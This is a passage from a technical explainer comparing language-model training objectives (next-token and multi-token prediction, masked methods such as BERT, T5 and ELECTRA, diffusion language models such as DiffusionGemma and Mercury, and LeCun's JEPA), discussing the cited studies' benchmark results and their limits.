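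The models differed in depth as well as in training objective. To keep the parameter counts about equal, the researchers removed three layers from the shared network in both multi-token methods to make room for the extra heads. This left those models with fewer layers for predicting the next token, which may account for some of their lower scores. Token-order prediction needs only one extra output layer, so its shared network kept its full depth.

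*KORMo* (2025), a report on an openly documented Korean and English model, describes a similar test at a smaller scale. Its developers trained models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English. The average over nine scores was 43.4 with next-token prediction and 41.4 with DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction. On easy science questions, the next-token model scored 65.2 and the multi-token model 49.1. The multi-token model did better on some question-answering tests, which the developers took as evidence that it had a stronger signal for reasoning and factual recall. That interpretation seems optimistic, because on one of these tests, OpenBookQA, the multi-token model scored 27.6 and the next-token model 23.0, while guessing among the four options would give 25.

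The developers kept next-token prediction for their full model. They note that DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 250 times as many, and that multi-token prediction may need a larger model and more data to help. The mixed results of Zuhri and colleagues at 7 billion parameters do not rule this out, since their models also trained on very little text by current standards.

### Faster generation is a separate benefit

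Multi-token prediction can be useful even if it teaches a model nothing extra. In self-speculative decoding, the additional heads propose the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in a single pass, much as it processes a known text in training. It keeps the proposals before the first one that differs from what its ordinary next-token head would have produced. The output is the same as with the next-token head alone, but takes fewer passes.

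Zuhri and colleagues measured how many tokens their models accepted per pass. At 7 billion parameters, the DeepSeek version averaged about 3, ordinary multi-token prediction between 2.1 and 2.5, and token-order prediction about 1.5. The benchmark ranking was nearly the reverse, with token-order prediction best and the DeepSeek version worst. Evidently, a head can predict the next few tokens well without improving the rest of the network. Developers may adopt multi-token prediction simply because it makes the finished model cheaper to run.

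## Filling in missing text

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict further ahead, but still only from the text that comes before. Masked-token prediction trains a model to fill in blanks using the words on both sides of each gap. In the first years of transformers, it was the more popular method for tasks such as classifying text.

### One sentence under six objectives

The table applies next-token prediction and five methods that fill in or check missing text to the sentence "The dog chased the cat upstairs and then fell asleep". Each of the sentence's ten words counts as one token. The last column gives typical shares from real training, which are lower than those in this example because the sentence is short.

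| Method | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Positions that count towards the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | The dog chased the cat upstairs and then fell | The next word at every point | 100% |
| BERT | The dog chased the (blank) upstairs and then (blank) asleep | "cat" and "fell" | 15% |
| T5 | The dog chased (gap A) and then fell asleep | (gap A) the cat upstairs | About 18% |
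| ELECTRA | The dog chased the ball upstairs and then fell asleep | "Replaced" for "ball", "original" for the other nine | 100% |
| XLNet | Every word except "cat" and "fell", then every word except "cat" | "fell", then "cat" | About 15% |
| Fill-in-the-middle | The dog chased (gap) and then fell asleep (fill) the cat upstairs | The next word at every point | 100% |

Google's BERT model made masking popular. Its creators, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), wanted every position in the network to draw on the whole sentence, so they had to hide tokens. If "cat" were visible, the network could just copy it. Blocking attention from that position to itself wouldn't be enough, because another word in the sentence, such as "upstairs", would take in information about "cat" in the first layer, and the blocked position could get it back from "upstairs" in the second.

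With m hidden tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/m) × the sum over hidden positions i of log P(wᵢ | the damaged text)

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the hidden tokens only, so the eight visible words in the example add nothing.

The blank symbol never appears in ordinary text, so a model that always trained with it might do worse when used on such text. Devlin and colleagues therefore replaced only 80% of the tokens they chose for prediction with the symbol. They swapped another 10% for random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged, and the model had to predict the original token in every case.

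T5, a later Google model described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), is trained to fill in runs of missing tokens, each replaced by a single marker. The network's encoder processes the damaged text in both directions, and its decoder then generates each marker followed by the missing tokens, from left to right. The decoder must also predict how many tokens are missing, whereas BERT gets one blank per token.

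In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) used a small masked-prediction network to fill the blanks with plausible words, and trained the main network to label every word as original or replaced. In the table, the small network predicted "ball" instead of "cat" but predicted "fell" correctly, so "fell" counts as original. With equal computation, ELECTRA scored 85.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 82.2 for BERT. Clark and colleagues attribute the higher score to learning from every position instead of 15% of them. But a yes-or-no label conveys at most 1 bit, while picking "cat" from a vocabulary of 30,000 can convey many more, so the share of positions included in the loss is only a rough measure of how much a model can learn from a text.

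*XLNet* (2019) keeps the chain rule but applies it in a random order. The words stay in their places, and the order only determines which of them the model can use for each prediction, so it can use words on either side of the one it predicts. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) explains that this avoids an assumption in BERT, which predicts the hidden tokens independently of each other. If both words of a city's name were hidden, BERT could produce "New Angeles", just as separate multi-token heads can. XLNet would use the first word to predict the second. In practice, according to Clark and colleagues, XLNet also learns from only about 15% of the tokens.

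Fill-in-the-middle changes only the training data. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022), Bavarian, Jun and colleagues moved a passage from the middle of a document to its end and trained on the result with ordinary next-token prediction. The model therefore processes the text on both sides of the passage before predicting it. The researchers found no loss of ordinary left-to-right ability across a wide range of model sizes, even when a large share of the documents had been rearranged.

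### Why both sides help with reading but not with writing

A standalone network in which every position can attend to every other, such as BERT, is called an encoder. A network with a causal mask, such as a GPT model, is called a decoder. If a text begins "The bat flew out of the cave", an encoder can use "flew" when computing the numbers at "bat", so those numbers can reflect whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A decoder can't use "flew" at that position because the word comes later.

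Access to context on both sides of a token matters for classification and for retrieval (finding documents relevant to a query). A retrieval system typically turns each document into one list of numbers, often by averaging over all its tokens, and compares it with the query's list. With a decoder, that average includes many positions that had access to only part of the text. A decoder can still do these tasks because its last position has access to the whole text, but it has to gather all the relevant information at that position.

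BERT is less suited to writing new text. It outputs exactly as many tokens as it receives, so a user would have to set the length of an answer in advance by adding blanks. It was also trained on mostly intact text, which prepares it poorly for text that is mostly blank. Training at every masking rate is one way to fix this, and it leads to diffusion language models. Writing with an encoder also takes more computation than writing with a decoder. In a decoder, earlier positions never depend on later ones, so the software can store their results and compute only the new token. In an encoder, each added token can change the results at every position, so the network has to process the whole text again.

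The last two problems don't apply to T5 in the same way, because its decoder writes from left to right and can store its earlier results.

### The winner depends on later training

In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary decoders, encoder-decoders like T5, and "prefix" decoders, which process the input in both directions and then write from left to right. They trained each design once with a form of next-token prediction and once with T5's kind of masking, on 168 billion tokens. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, but both took about the same computation because each token passes through only half of an encoder-decoder.

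The researchers first tested the models right after pretraining by prompting them with tasks they had not trained on. They left out the masked models, which don't respond usefully to prompts at this stage. On the broader of two sets of tests, where guessing would score 32.9, the ordinary decoder scored 44.2, the prefix decoder 43.5 and the encoder-decoder 39.9. The ordinary decoder had an advantage because the other two designs can't be trained to predict the tokens in the prefix, so they learned from only half as many predictions.

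They then fine-tuned all the models on a large collection of tasks written as instructions, and the ranking reversed. The encoder-decoder trained by masking was now the best, by a wide margin on the second set of tests. An ordinary decoder trained by masking was among the worst. Masking therefore helped only when the network could also use both sides of the input, so the result depended on both the objective and the architecture.

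A model can also switch from next-token prediction to masking partway through training. Wang and colleagues took a decoder that had trained on next-token prediction for 168 billion tokens, removed the causal mask, and trained it to fill in masked text for 51 billion more. After fine-tuning, it did clearly better than a decoder that had spent all 219 billion tokens on next-token prediction.

### Encoders and decoders with the same training data

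*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Ettin models, pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in the causal mask and the training objective.

On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Encoders were also better at retrieval. Decoders were better on average at generative tasks, with large leads in recalling facts and choosing sensible continuations. There were exceptions, such as ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 on it and the decoder 33.6, even though the encoder had to answer by filling in blanks at the end of the text.

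Weller and colleagues also trained each finished model on the opposite objective for 50 billion tokens. The extra training didn't close the gap in either direction. At 400 million parameters, a converted decoder scored 41.4 on retrieval, against 42.2 for the original encoder. At 1 billion parameters, a converted encoder scored 18.9 on the GSM8K mathematics test, against 32.0 for the original decoder.

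A study from the same month seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models on up to about 100 billion tokens, with some trained further, and fine-tuned them more than 15,000 times to average out random variation. Masking alone generally beat next-token prediction alone, most clearly at answering questions about a passage. But next-token models were ahead early in training, and they still kept pace with masked models at the end on labelling individual words, such as names. For a fixed amount of training, spending the first quarter on next-token prediction and the rest on masking reliably beat masking throughout. Adding masked training to a finished next-token model also worked better than adding it to a masked model.

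Both studies used roughly 50 billion tokens for conversion, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the converted models with an encoder trained on about 150 billion tokens in total, while Weller and colleagues used one trained on up to 2 trillion. Weller and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction learns faster from a small amount of text because every token counts towards its loss, and that this advantage fades as the data grows. That explanation fits the early lead of the next-token models in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, though nobody seems to have tested the mixed schedule at 2 trillion tokens.

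Temporarily changing the objective can help even an encoder that has already had a lot of masked training. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted existing encoders to medical text. One version trained on masking throughout, while the other trained on next-token prediction and then returned briefly to masking. On eight French medical tasks, the version that switched objectives averaged 61.6 and the masking-only version 58.9, with the same data and computation. In English the gain was under one point, possibly because the original English model had already trained on some medical text.

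The next-token phase leaves a benefit even though the finished models use both sides of the text and never predict the next token. To find out where the benefit comes from, Touchent and de la Clergerie kept the lowest eight of the 22 layers fixed during that phase, and the advantage disappeared. It remained when they fixed seven middle layers instead. They argue that a loss on every token changes the early layers more than masking does, and that the return to masking doesn't undo this change.

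### How much text to hide

A higher masking rate gives a model more predictions to learn from but less context for each one. In the T5 experiments, the rate mattered little up to 25%, but 50% clearly lowered scores on GLUE and on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained encoders for much longer, until their test scores stopped improving, and found that the best rate depends on the task. Low rates were better for classification and high rates for retrieval at all three model sizes. A rate of 6% gave 89.5 on GLUE, and 50% gave 45.0 on BEIR, a set of retrieval tests. A compromise of 30% gave 88.3 and 44.2. Training on a mixture of texts masked at 5% and 50%, with a separate output layer for each, gave 89.4 and 45.1, so a single model could roughly match the 6% model on GLUE and the 50% model on BEIR.

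The same trade-off affects ELECTRA. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026), a model trained with ELECTRA's method scored 87.8 on GLUE, against 86.4 for a modern BERT, but only 34.3 on retrieval, against 43.0. Park and colleagues found that ELECTRA's advantage in classification was largest when about 15% of tokens were changed and almost vanished at 3%. Since low rates are best for classification anyway, they see little reason to give up ordinary masking.

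Two other findings raise doubts about how well masking scales. Park and colleagues trained encoders on 8.8 trillion tokens, and scores after fine-tuning levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion even though the loss kept falling. A decoder they examined kept improving, but it came from another project and had different training data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

Dervishi and colleagues measured what BERT-style encoders learn before fine-tuning by fitting a simple classifier to their outputs. A model with 239 million parameters scored 67.4 on GLUE, while one with 1.21 billion scored only 64.6. They attribute this to the last layers, which become specialized in restoring hidden tokens. Their alternative, CrossBERT, uses a small separate network to restore the tokens. It processes each text twice, hiding half the tokens the first time and the other half the second, so every token contributes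 to the loss. CrossBERT scored 73.8 with the simple classifier. With full fine-tuning, it scored 86.6 and BERT scored 86.4, so the weakness matters mainly when an encoder is used without fine-tuning.

### Why next-token prediction became the default

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large next-token model could do many tasks from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Before that, developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each task. Wang and colleagues' results support prompting as a good technical reason for the move to next-token prediction, because the ordinary decoder performed best straight after pretraining. Prompting is a weaker reason now that developers fine-tune nearly every model they release. However, the tests that favoured the masked encoder-decoder after fine-tuning measured accuracy on set tasks, and Wang and colleagues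 warn that this design may not suit open-ended writing.

GPT needs less computation than BERT to generate text, which is a good reason to prefer it for a chat assistant, but a much weaker reason to prefer it over T5. Next-token prediction also gets more signal from each token, which is an advantage at least early in training. By 100 billion tokens, masked models had mostly caught up on the tasks encoders are used for, and ELECTRA and CrossBERT show that a model can use both sides of a text and still learn from every position. Fill-in-the-middle training weakened the case for masking, since it let next-token models fill gaps with little or no downside.

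*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) attributes the shift away from encoder-decoders mostly to the success of the GPT models, rather than to any lack of capability in the older design. After GPT-3 succeeded, most of the money and engineering went into decoders, while many people working on classification were still using encoders from 2019. The controlled comparisons stop at about 1 billion parameters for encoders and 11 billion for encoder-decoders. They give good reason to use next-token prediction to train a model that writes. But nobody has published a comparison with a masked encoder-decoder built with the same effort at the size of today's largest models, so we don't know whether next-token prediction would have beaten it.

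### Where masked training is still used

Masked encoders remain common in systems that must process a lot of text with little compute but don't need to write any. Their uses include finding documents for a chat assistant, filtering training data for larger models, and scoring outputs for reinforcement learning, according to Park and colleagues. Weller and colleagues report that people downloaded the smaller of the original BERT models 90 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025. Fill-in-the-middle is useful in code editors, where a programmer's cursor usually has code both before and after it.

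However, the top models on retrieval leaderboards have been decoders with at least 7 billion parameters, adapted for the task. Weller and colleagues think an encoder with 3 billion parameters would probably beat them, but they are extrapolating from their smaller models.

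## Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models learn to fill in blanks, as BERT does, but they train on text with any proportion of its tokens blanked out. This lets them generate text by starting with only blanks and filling them in over several passes. The idea comes from image generators, which learn to turn random noise into pictures.

Supporters claim that diffusion models generate text faster, learn more from limited text, and learn skills that left-to-right training misses. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a model could generate text quickly without having learned more from its training data or gained different skills.

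### Training at every masking rate

The most common type is masked diffusion. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, describe a standard version. Applied to a sentence of six tokens, "The dog chased the cat upstairs", one training step goes like this:

1. The procedure draws a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1. Suppose it draws 0.5.
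2. It hides each token with probability r, independently of the others. Suppose this leaves "The □ chased the □ □", where □ marks a blank.
3. The network, in which every position can attend to every other, predicts all the hidden tokens at once. Suppose it gives "dog", "cat" and "upstairs" probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The costs are 2, 1 and 3 bits, or 6 bits in total.
4. The procedure divides the total by r, which gives 6 / 0.5 = 12 bits, and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

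Averaged over many draws, this is

loss = −average over r and masks of (1/r) × the sum over hidden positions i of log P(wᵢ | visible tokens)

Dividing by r compensates for the tokens that stay visible. When r is 0.5, about half the tokens count towards the loss, so doubling their loss gives an estimate for the whole sentence. When r is 0.1, usually at most one token is masked, and its loss is multiplied by ten. The weight grows without limit as r approaches zero, which makes training noisy. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) dropped the weight during training but kept it when measuring the loss, and needed about 12% less computation to reach the same result.

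### Many token orders in one loss

Because r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the loss for the six-token sentence equals the average loss per hidden token when six tokens are hidden, plus the average when five are hidden, and so on down to one.

That sum is also the average loss from predicting the sentence one token at a time in a random order. The model starts with six blanks and fills them one by one, choosing each blank at random. The chain rule works for any fixed order, and six tokens have 720 possible orders. Masked diffusion therefore amounts to training on all 720 orders at once, including left-to-right.

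Masked diffusion gives a model much more to learn from a sentence than next-token prediction does. For a six-token sentence, next-token prediction poses six problems, one for each token given the tokens before it. In masked diffusion, each token can be hidden along with any combination of the other five, which makes 6 × 32 = 192 problems. Some of these involve predicting an earlier token from a later one, which is probably why the diffusion model LLaDA did well at recalling the line that comes before a given line of a poem.

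The link with token orders also explains why the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on a model's true negative log-likelihood. A perfect model would give the sentence the same probability in every order, but a trained one doesn't. Suppose there are just two orders, and the model gives the sentence a probability of 1/4 in one and 1/16 in the other. The negative log-likelihoods are 2 and 4 bits, so the loss is their average, 3 bits. But a model that picks one of the orders at random produces the sentence with a probability of (1/4 + 1/16) / 2 = 5/32, which corresponds to only 2.68 bits. The average of the negative logarithms is never lower than the negative logarithm of the average probability. A next-token model's loss is its exact negative log-likelihood, so a diffusion model with a slightly higher loss may be the better predictor.

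### Filling in the blanks

To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them. A sampling routine keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank, and the model runs again on the result:

| Pass | Text after the pass |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | The □ □ the □ □ |
| 2 | The dog □ the cat □ |
| 3 | The dog chased the cat upstairs |

Here the model writes six tokens in three passes, while a next-token model would need six. But each pass takes more computation, because the network must process every position again, as BERT does.

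The routine also chooses the tokens within a pass independently of one another. In the second pass, "dog" might be the likeliest word for both blanks, which would give "The dog □ the dog □". The same weakness produces "New Angeles" in multi-token prediction. Filling one blank per pass avoids it but is slower. Masked diffusion also keeps each token fixed once it is placed, so the model can't correct a mistake.

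### Choosing the order

Being able to generate tokens in any order should help most with problems that are hard to solve from left to right. In a Sudoku puzzle, the digits already in a cell's row, column and box sometimes leave only one possibility, while other cells still have several. People fill in the certain cells first, and each new digit narrows down the rest. A model that writes the grid from left to right has to commit to a digit for the first empty cell before filling any others, even if it takes several deductions to work out that digit. The path-star task, which is easy only when worked backwards from the goal, has a similar structure. A masked diffusion model can instead start with the cell it is most confident about, then use that digit to reconsider the others.

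Being able to use any order doesn't make a model good at Sudoku. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, DiffusionGemma still had 31 cells wrong after 30 passes over a puzzle, while a version fine-tuned on Sudoku filled in every cell correctly. The model can also change digits it has already written, so choosing a good order isn't its only advantage. The demonstration covers only one puzzle and doesn't include a next-token model with the same fine-tuning, so it is only weak evidence for diffusion.

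The order in which a model fills in words seems to matter less in ordinary text. Sahoo and colleagues point out that diffusion models effectively write from left to right when they fill in their most confident predictions first. The word after a finished phrase is usually easier to predict than one in the middle of a long gap.

### Other kinds of noise

Uniform-state diffusion damages text by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so "The dog chased" might become "The seven chased". The wrong tokens aren't marked, and the network can change any token on any pass, so it can correct its own mistakes. This helps when it writes in few passes. Continuous diffusion is closer to image diffusion. It turns each token into a list of numbers and adds noise to them, and the network learns to remove the noise. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), real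 tokens occupy a tiny part of the space of possible lists. The process can drift into regions that correspond to no word, and rounding to the nearest token then gives incoherent text. Methods that work directly on tokens had largely replaced continuous ones, but in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), Dieleman sees the continuous approach making a comeback.

### Learning from repeated data

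Sahoo and colleagues found that when every training token is new, masked diffusion needs 14 to 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest two reasons. A next-token model trains on a single order and can specialize in it, while a diffusion model has to learn a vast number of orders. The loss also covers every position in next-token training, but only the masked positions in diffusion training.

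Prabhudesai and colleagues asked whether diffusion models need more computation or just more data, since earlier comparisons had increased both together. They trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, with up to 800 passes over the same text. The two kinds of model had the same network design and training settings, and differed only in the attention mask and the objective.

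After a single pass over 100 million tokens, the next-token model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model, 7.07 against 10.65. The best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes. Further training caused overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

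To measure the value of repetition, the researchers used a formula from earlier work on next-token models. If U is the number of different tokens and E the number of passes, the repeated text is worth

effective tokens = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

fresh tokens, where R indicates how many passes it takes for repetition to lose most of its value. Their fits put R at about 31 for next-token prediction and about 500 for diffusion. A hundred passes over 100 million tokens would then be worth about 3 billion fresh tokens to a next-token model and about 9 billion to a diffusion model. The next-token figure is less reliable, because the formula has no way to represent overfitting and fitted those models less well.

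From these fits they also calculated how much computation diffusion needs before it overtakes next-token prediction:

critical computation ≈ 192 × U^2.174

The formula puts the crossover for 100 million tokens at about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ten times as much text raises it about 150 times. For the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives about 8 × 10³⁰ operations, more than 200,000 times what that training run used by the usual estimate (six operations per parameter per token). The formula was fitted to such small datasets that it is unreliable at this scale, but it does not support using diffusion where text is plentiful. It is more relevant to fields with little data, such as robotics or medicine, or to a future in which computing power keeps growing after developers have used up the available text.

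The diffusion model had the lower loss and also scored higher on most tests. With 500 million tokens, it scored 79.1 on SciQ, a set of science questions, while the next-token model scored 67.8. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, the diffusion model scored 22.3 and the next-token model 15.1. The next-token model did better on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and slightly better on one other test.

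The researchers then changed the next-token training to look for the source of diffusion's advantage. Masking some input tokens or randomly dropping attention connections didn't stop the overfitting, but training on several token orders did. With 16 orders, a next-token model came close to diffusion's loss after 100 passes. This supports the idea that the variety of orders works like extra data, and suggests that next-token prediction can get the same benefit when trained on multiple orders.

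### Does the advantage survive better regularization?

Regularization is any technique that discourages memorizing. One of the simplest is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep supporting it. Prabhudesai and colleagues set weight decay to 0.1, a common value, for both diffusion and next-token models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected that this was much too weak for next-token models that train on the same text many times.

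They trained both kinds on 100 million tokens, first with the usual weight decay and then with much stronger decay. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

| Weight decay | Next-token prediction | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead is reproduced in the first row but disappears in the second, and the losses were also comparable at 140 and 664 million parameters. The diffusion loss of 3.48 is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that next-token prediction, at 3.42, is better. But most of the gap that Prabhudesai and colleagues reported seems to have arisen because the next-token models were poorly regularized.

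The comparison wasn't quite even, because Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay for the next-token models, but gave the diffusion models the same weight decay and left their other settings unchanged. Diffusion models might outperform next-token models again if they were tuned separately, but there is no good evidence yet that they learn more from scarce text than well-regularized next-token models. They do seem less sensitive to poor settings, since they didn't collapse after many passes even with weak weight decay.

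Masking can still help a well-regularized next-token model. Xu and colleagues added a second term to the loss, in which the model predicts the next token from a copy of the text with some tokens masked. Given "The □ chased the", for example, it has to predict "cat". This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, from 3.347 to 3.317 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit from masking the input, but they used weak weight decay and didn't also train on an unmasked copy. The added term requires a second pass through the network for every batch, so it makes sense only when computing power is more plentiful than text, but it doesn't change how the finished model generates text.

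In a small study, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, independent researcher Vicentino (2026) trained a next-token model and a diffusion model on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. The next-token model began to overfit after four to five passes through the data, while the diffusion model was still improving when training ended after about six and a half. But weak regularization can make such a comparison misleading, and the weight decay here was only 0.01, a tenth of the setting that Xu and colleagues found too weak. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and each model was trained only once.

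Vicentino also found that the diffusion model's stories had more varied openings. Of 1,000 stories from the next-token model, 99.8% began with "Once", and 3.3% had a unique five-word opening. For the diffusion model, 93.4% of the openings were unique, though the text had more grammatical errors. The sampling settings probably explain part of the difference, because the diffusion model used a higher starting temperature and a repetition penalty. Many of its stories also began in the middle of a scene. The next-token model's repeated use of "Once" is partly accurate prediction, since "Once upon a time" is the most common opening in the training data. The two models were nearly equal on measures of variety within the text.

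### Why perplexity misleads

Researchers usually compare next-token models by loss or perplexity. These measures work poorly for comparing different types of diffusion model, because each type has its own upper bound on the true negative log-likelihood, and some bounds may be looser than others. Perplexity also doesn't reflect how many passes a model needs to produce good text.

Sahoo and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens each. In their smaller experiments, uniform-state diffusion had looked worse than masked diffusion, since it needed about 23 times as much computation as next-token prediction to match its perplexity. The larger models scored as follows, with the mathematics test (GSM8K) taken after fine-tuning:

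| Objective | ARC-Easy (science) | BoolQ (reading) | PIQA (physical common sense) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 72.7 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 62.9 |
| Masked diffusion | 50.5 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 58.8 |
| Uniform-state diffusion | 53.4 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 65.8 |

Uniform-state diffusion had the worst perplexity of the three but the best mathematics score. All the models generated their answers one token at a time from left to right, so the higher score can't be explained by generating tokens in parallel or in a better order. This result is the best sign in these experiments that diffusion training can teach a model something useful that next-token training doesn't, but the lead was three points on one test, after fine-tuning on 385,000 mathematics examples.

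Next-token prediction scores much higher in the other columns. These tests score a model by the probability it gives to each possible answer, and a diffusion model can only estimate that probability, which may lower its score. But a gap of about 20 points on easy science questions is hard to explain by the scoring method alone. When text is plentiful, models trained with next-token prediction seem to learn more from the same number of tokens.

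Perplexity also predicted speed poorly. Next-token models produced the best text but were the slowest. Above about 200 tokens per second, one of the diffusion types always produced better text than next-token models at the same speed, and for most of that range it was uniform-state diffusion.

### What released models show

Masked diffusion works at a moderate scale. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model with results similar to those of Llama 3 8B. The two models were trained on different data, so we can't tell from this comparison which objective is more efficient. Most recent releases have instead competed on speed.

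Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. According to its technical report, the model starts each block of text with 256 random tokens and refines them all together, in about 12 passes on average and 48 at most. It then adds the finished block to the context and starts the next, so a long answer is still generated from left to right, but in blocks instead of single tokens.

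An ordinary next-token model has to move billions of parameters from memory to the processor for each token it writes. This takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the processor is idle most of the time. DiffusionGemma is faster because it produces about 20 tokens per pass, compared with 3 to 6 for a next-token model with speculative decoding. In Google's launch figures, as The Decoder reports them, DiffusionGemma wrote 1,107 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, while the Gemma 4 model of the same size wrote 303. Gemma 4 models with multi-token prediction reached between 190 and 440, depending on their size.

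These figures are for one user at a time. A busy cloud service already keeps its processors occupied by handling many requests together, so DiffusionGemma's extra arithmetic can make it more expensive to run there than an ordinary model, according to Google. Diffusion is therefore most attractive on a private machine or where a quick answer is worth a higher price.

It also costs some quality. The model card published by NVIDIA, with more results in a copy from Interfaze, compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4:

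| Test | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2% | 82.3% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6% | 64.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 11.0% | 8.7% |

DiffusionGemma is ahead only on the last test, where both scores are low. It trails by the most in mathematics and reasoning, where diffusion was supposed to help.

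DiffusionGemma's scores are not a fair test of diffusion as a way of learning, because Google made the model by converting the finished Gemma 4, which had been trained with next-token prediction and post-training. The conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as the original training. Most of DiffusionGemma's knowledge therefore comes from next-token prediction, and its lower scores could be due to the new objective, the short conversion or the small number of passes. The converted model can still generate one token at a time with only slightly worse results than the original, which suggests that the conversion did little damage and that much of the loss comes from generating tokens in parallel.

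The American company Inception sells diffusion models under the name Mercury. Inception says Mercury 2, from early 2026, was the first diffusion model to reason at length before answering. Microsoft Azure's *Mercury-2* page gives its speed as about 1,000 tokens per second, 5 to 10 times that of small next-token models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports a similar speed for its successor and a "40% increase in intelligence".

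Inception announced Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* describes it as more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury but just as fast, at 1,068 tokens per second, and at least as good as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic built those two models for speed and low cost, and both companies have stronger ones. Constantin (2026) notes in *Inception's Mercury 3* that the benchmark results are the company's own. If independent tests confirm them, diffusion will have caught up with next-token models in the part of the market where speed matters most, and DiffusionGemma's loss of quality will look less like an unavoidable result of generating tokens in parallel.

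## Predicting representations in place of tokens

Nearly all the objectives described so far score a model on tokens. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun argues that a model should instead predict an internal representation of the missing data, which can leave out details that no model could predict. The argument applies most directly to images, video and robots.

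### Why predicting pixels is wasteful

Suppose a model has to predict the next frame of a video in which a car passes a tree on a windy day. The car's position is easy to predict from its speed, but no model can predict how every leaf will move. If the car covers 100 pixels and the leaves cover 5,000, and the model's errors are about the same size on every pixel, then predicting the car perfectly removes only about 2% of the total error. Most of the training signal therefore pushes the model to use its capacity on the leaves.

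In a video of a car passing trees, a representation could record the car's position and speed but omit the leaves. A model that predicts the next representation would then gain nothing by modelling the leaves. A video generator can produce one plausible arrangement of leaves instead of predicting the real one, but it still has to learn what moving leaves look like.

The weakness of this objective is that it favours predictable information, which isn't always important. A pedestrian's next step is very important but hard to predict, unlike a pattern on a wall, which is perfectly predictable and usually useless. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models of this kind favoured distractors that persisted from frame to frame.

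### How a JEPA works

LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. (An embedding is another word for a representation.) Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, describe the standard version for images:

1. The procedure cuts an image into patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into representations.
3. A second network, the target encoder, processes the whole image. Its representations of the hidden patches serve as the right answers.
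4. A third network, the predictor, receives the encoder's output and the position of a hidden patch, and predicts the representation of that patch.

The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the target:

loss = average over hidden patches j of ‖predictor(encoder(visible patches), j) − target encoder(image)ⱼ‖²

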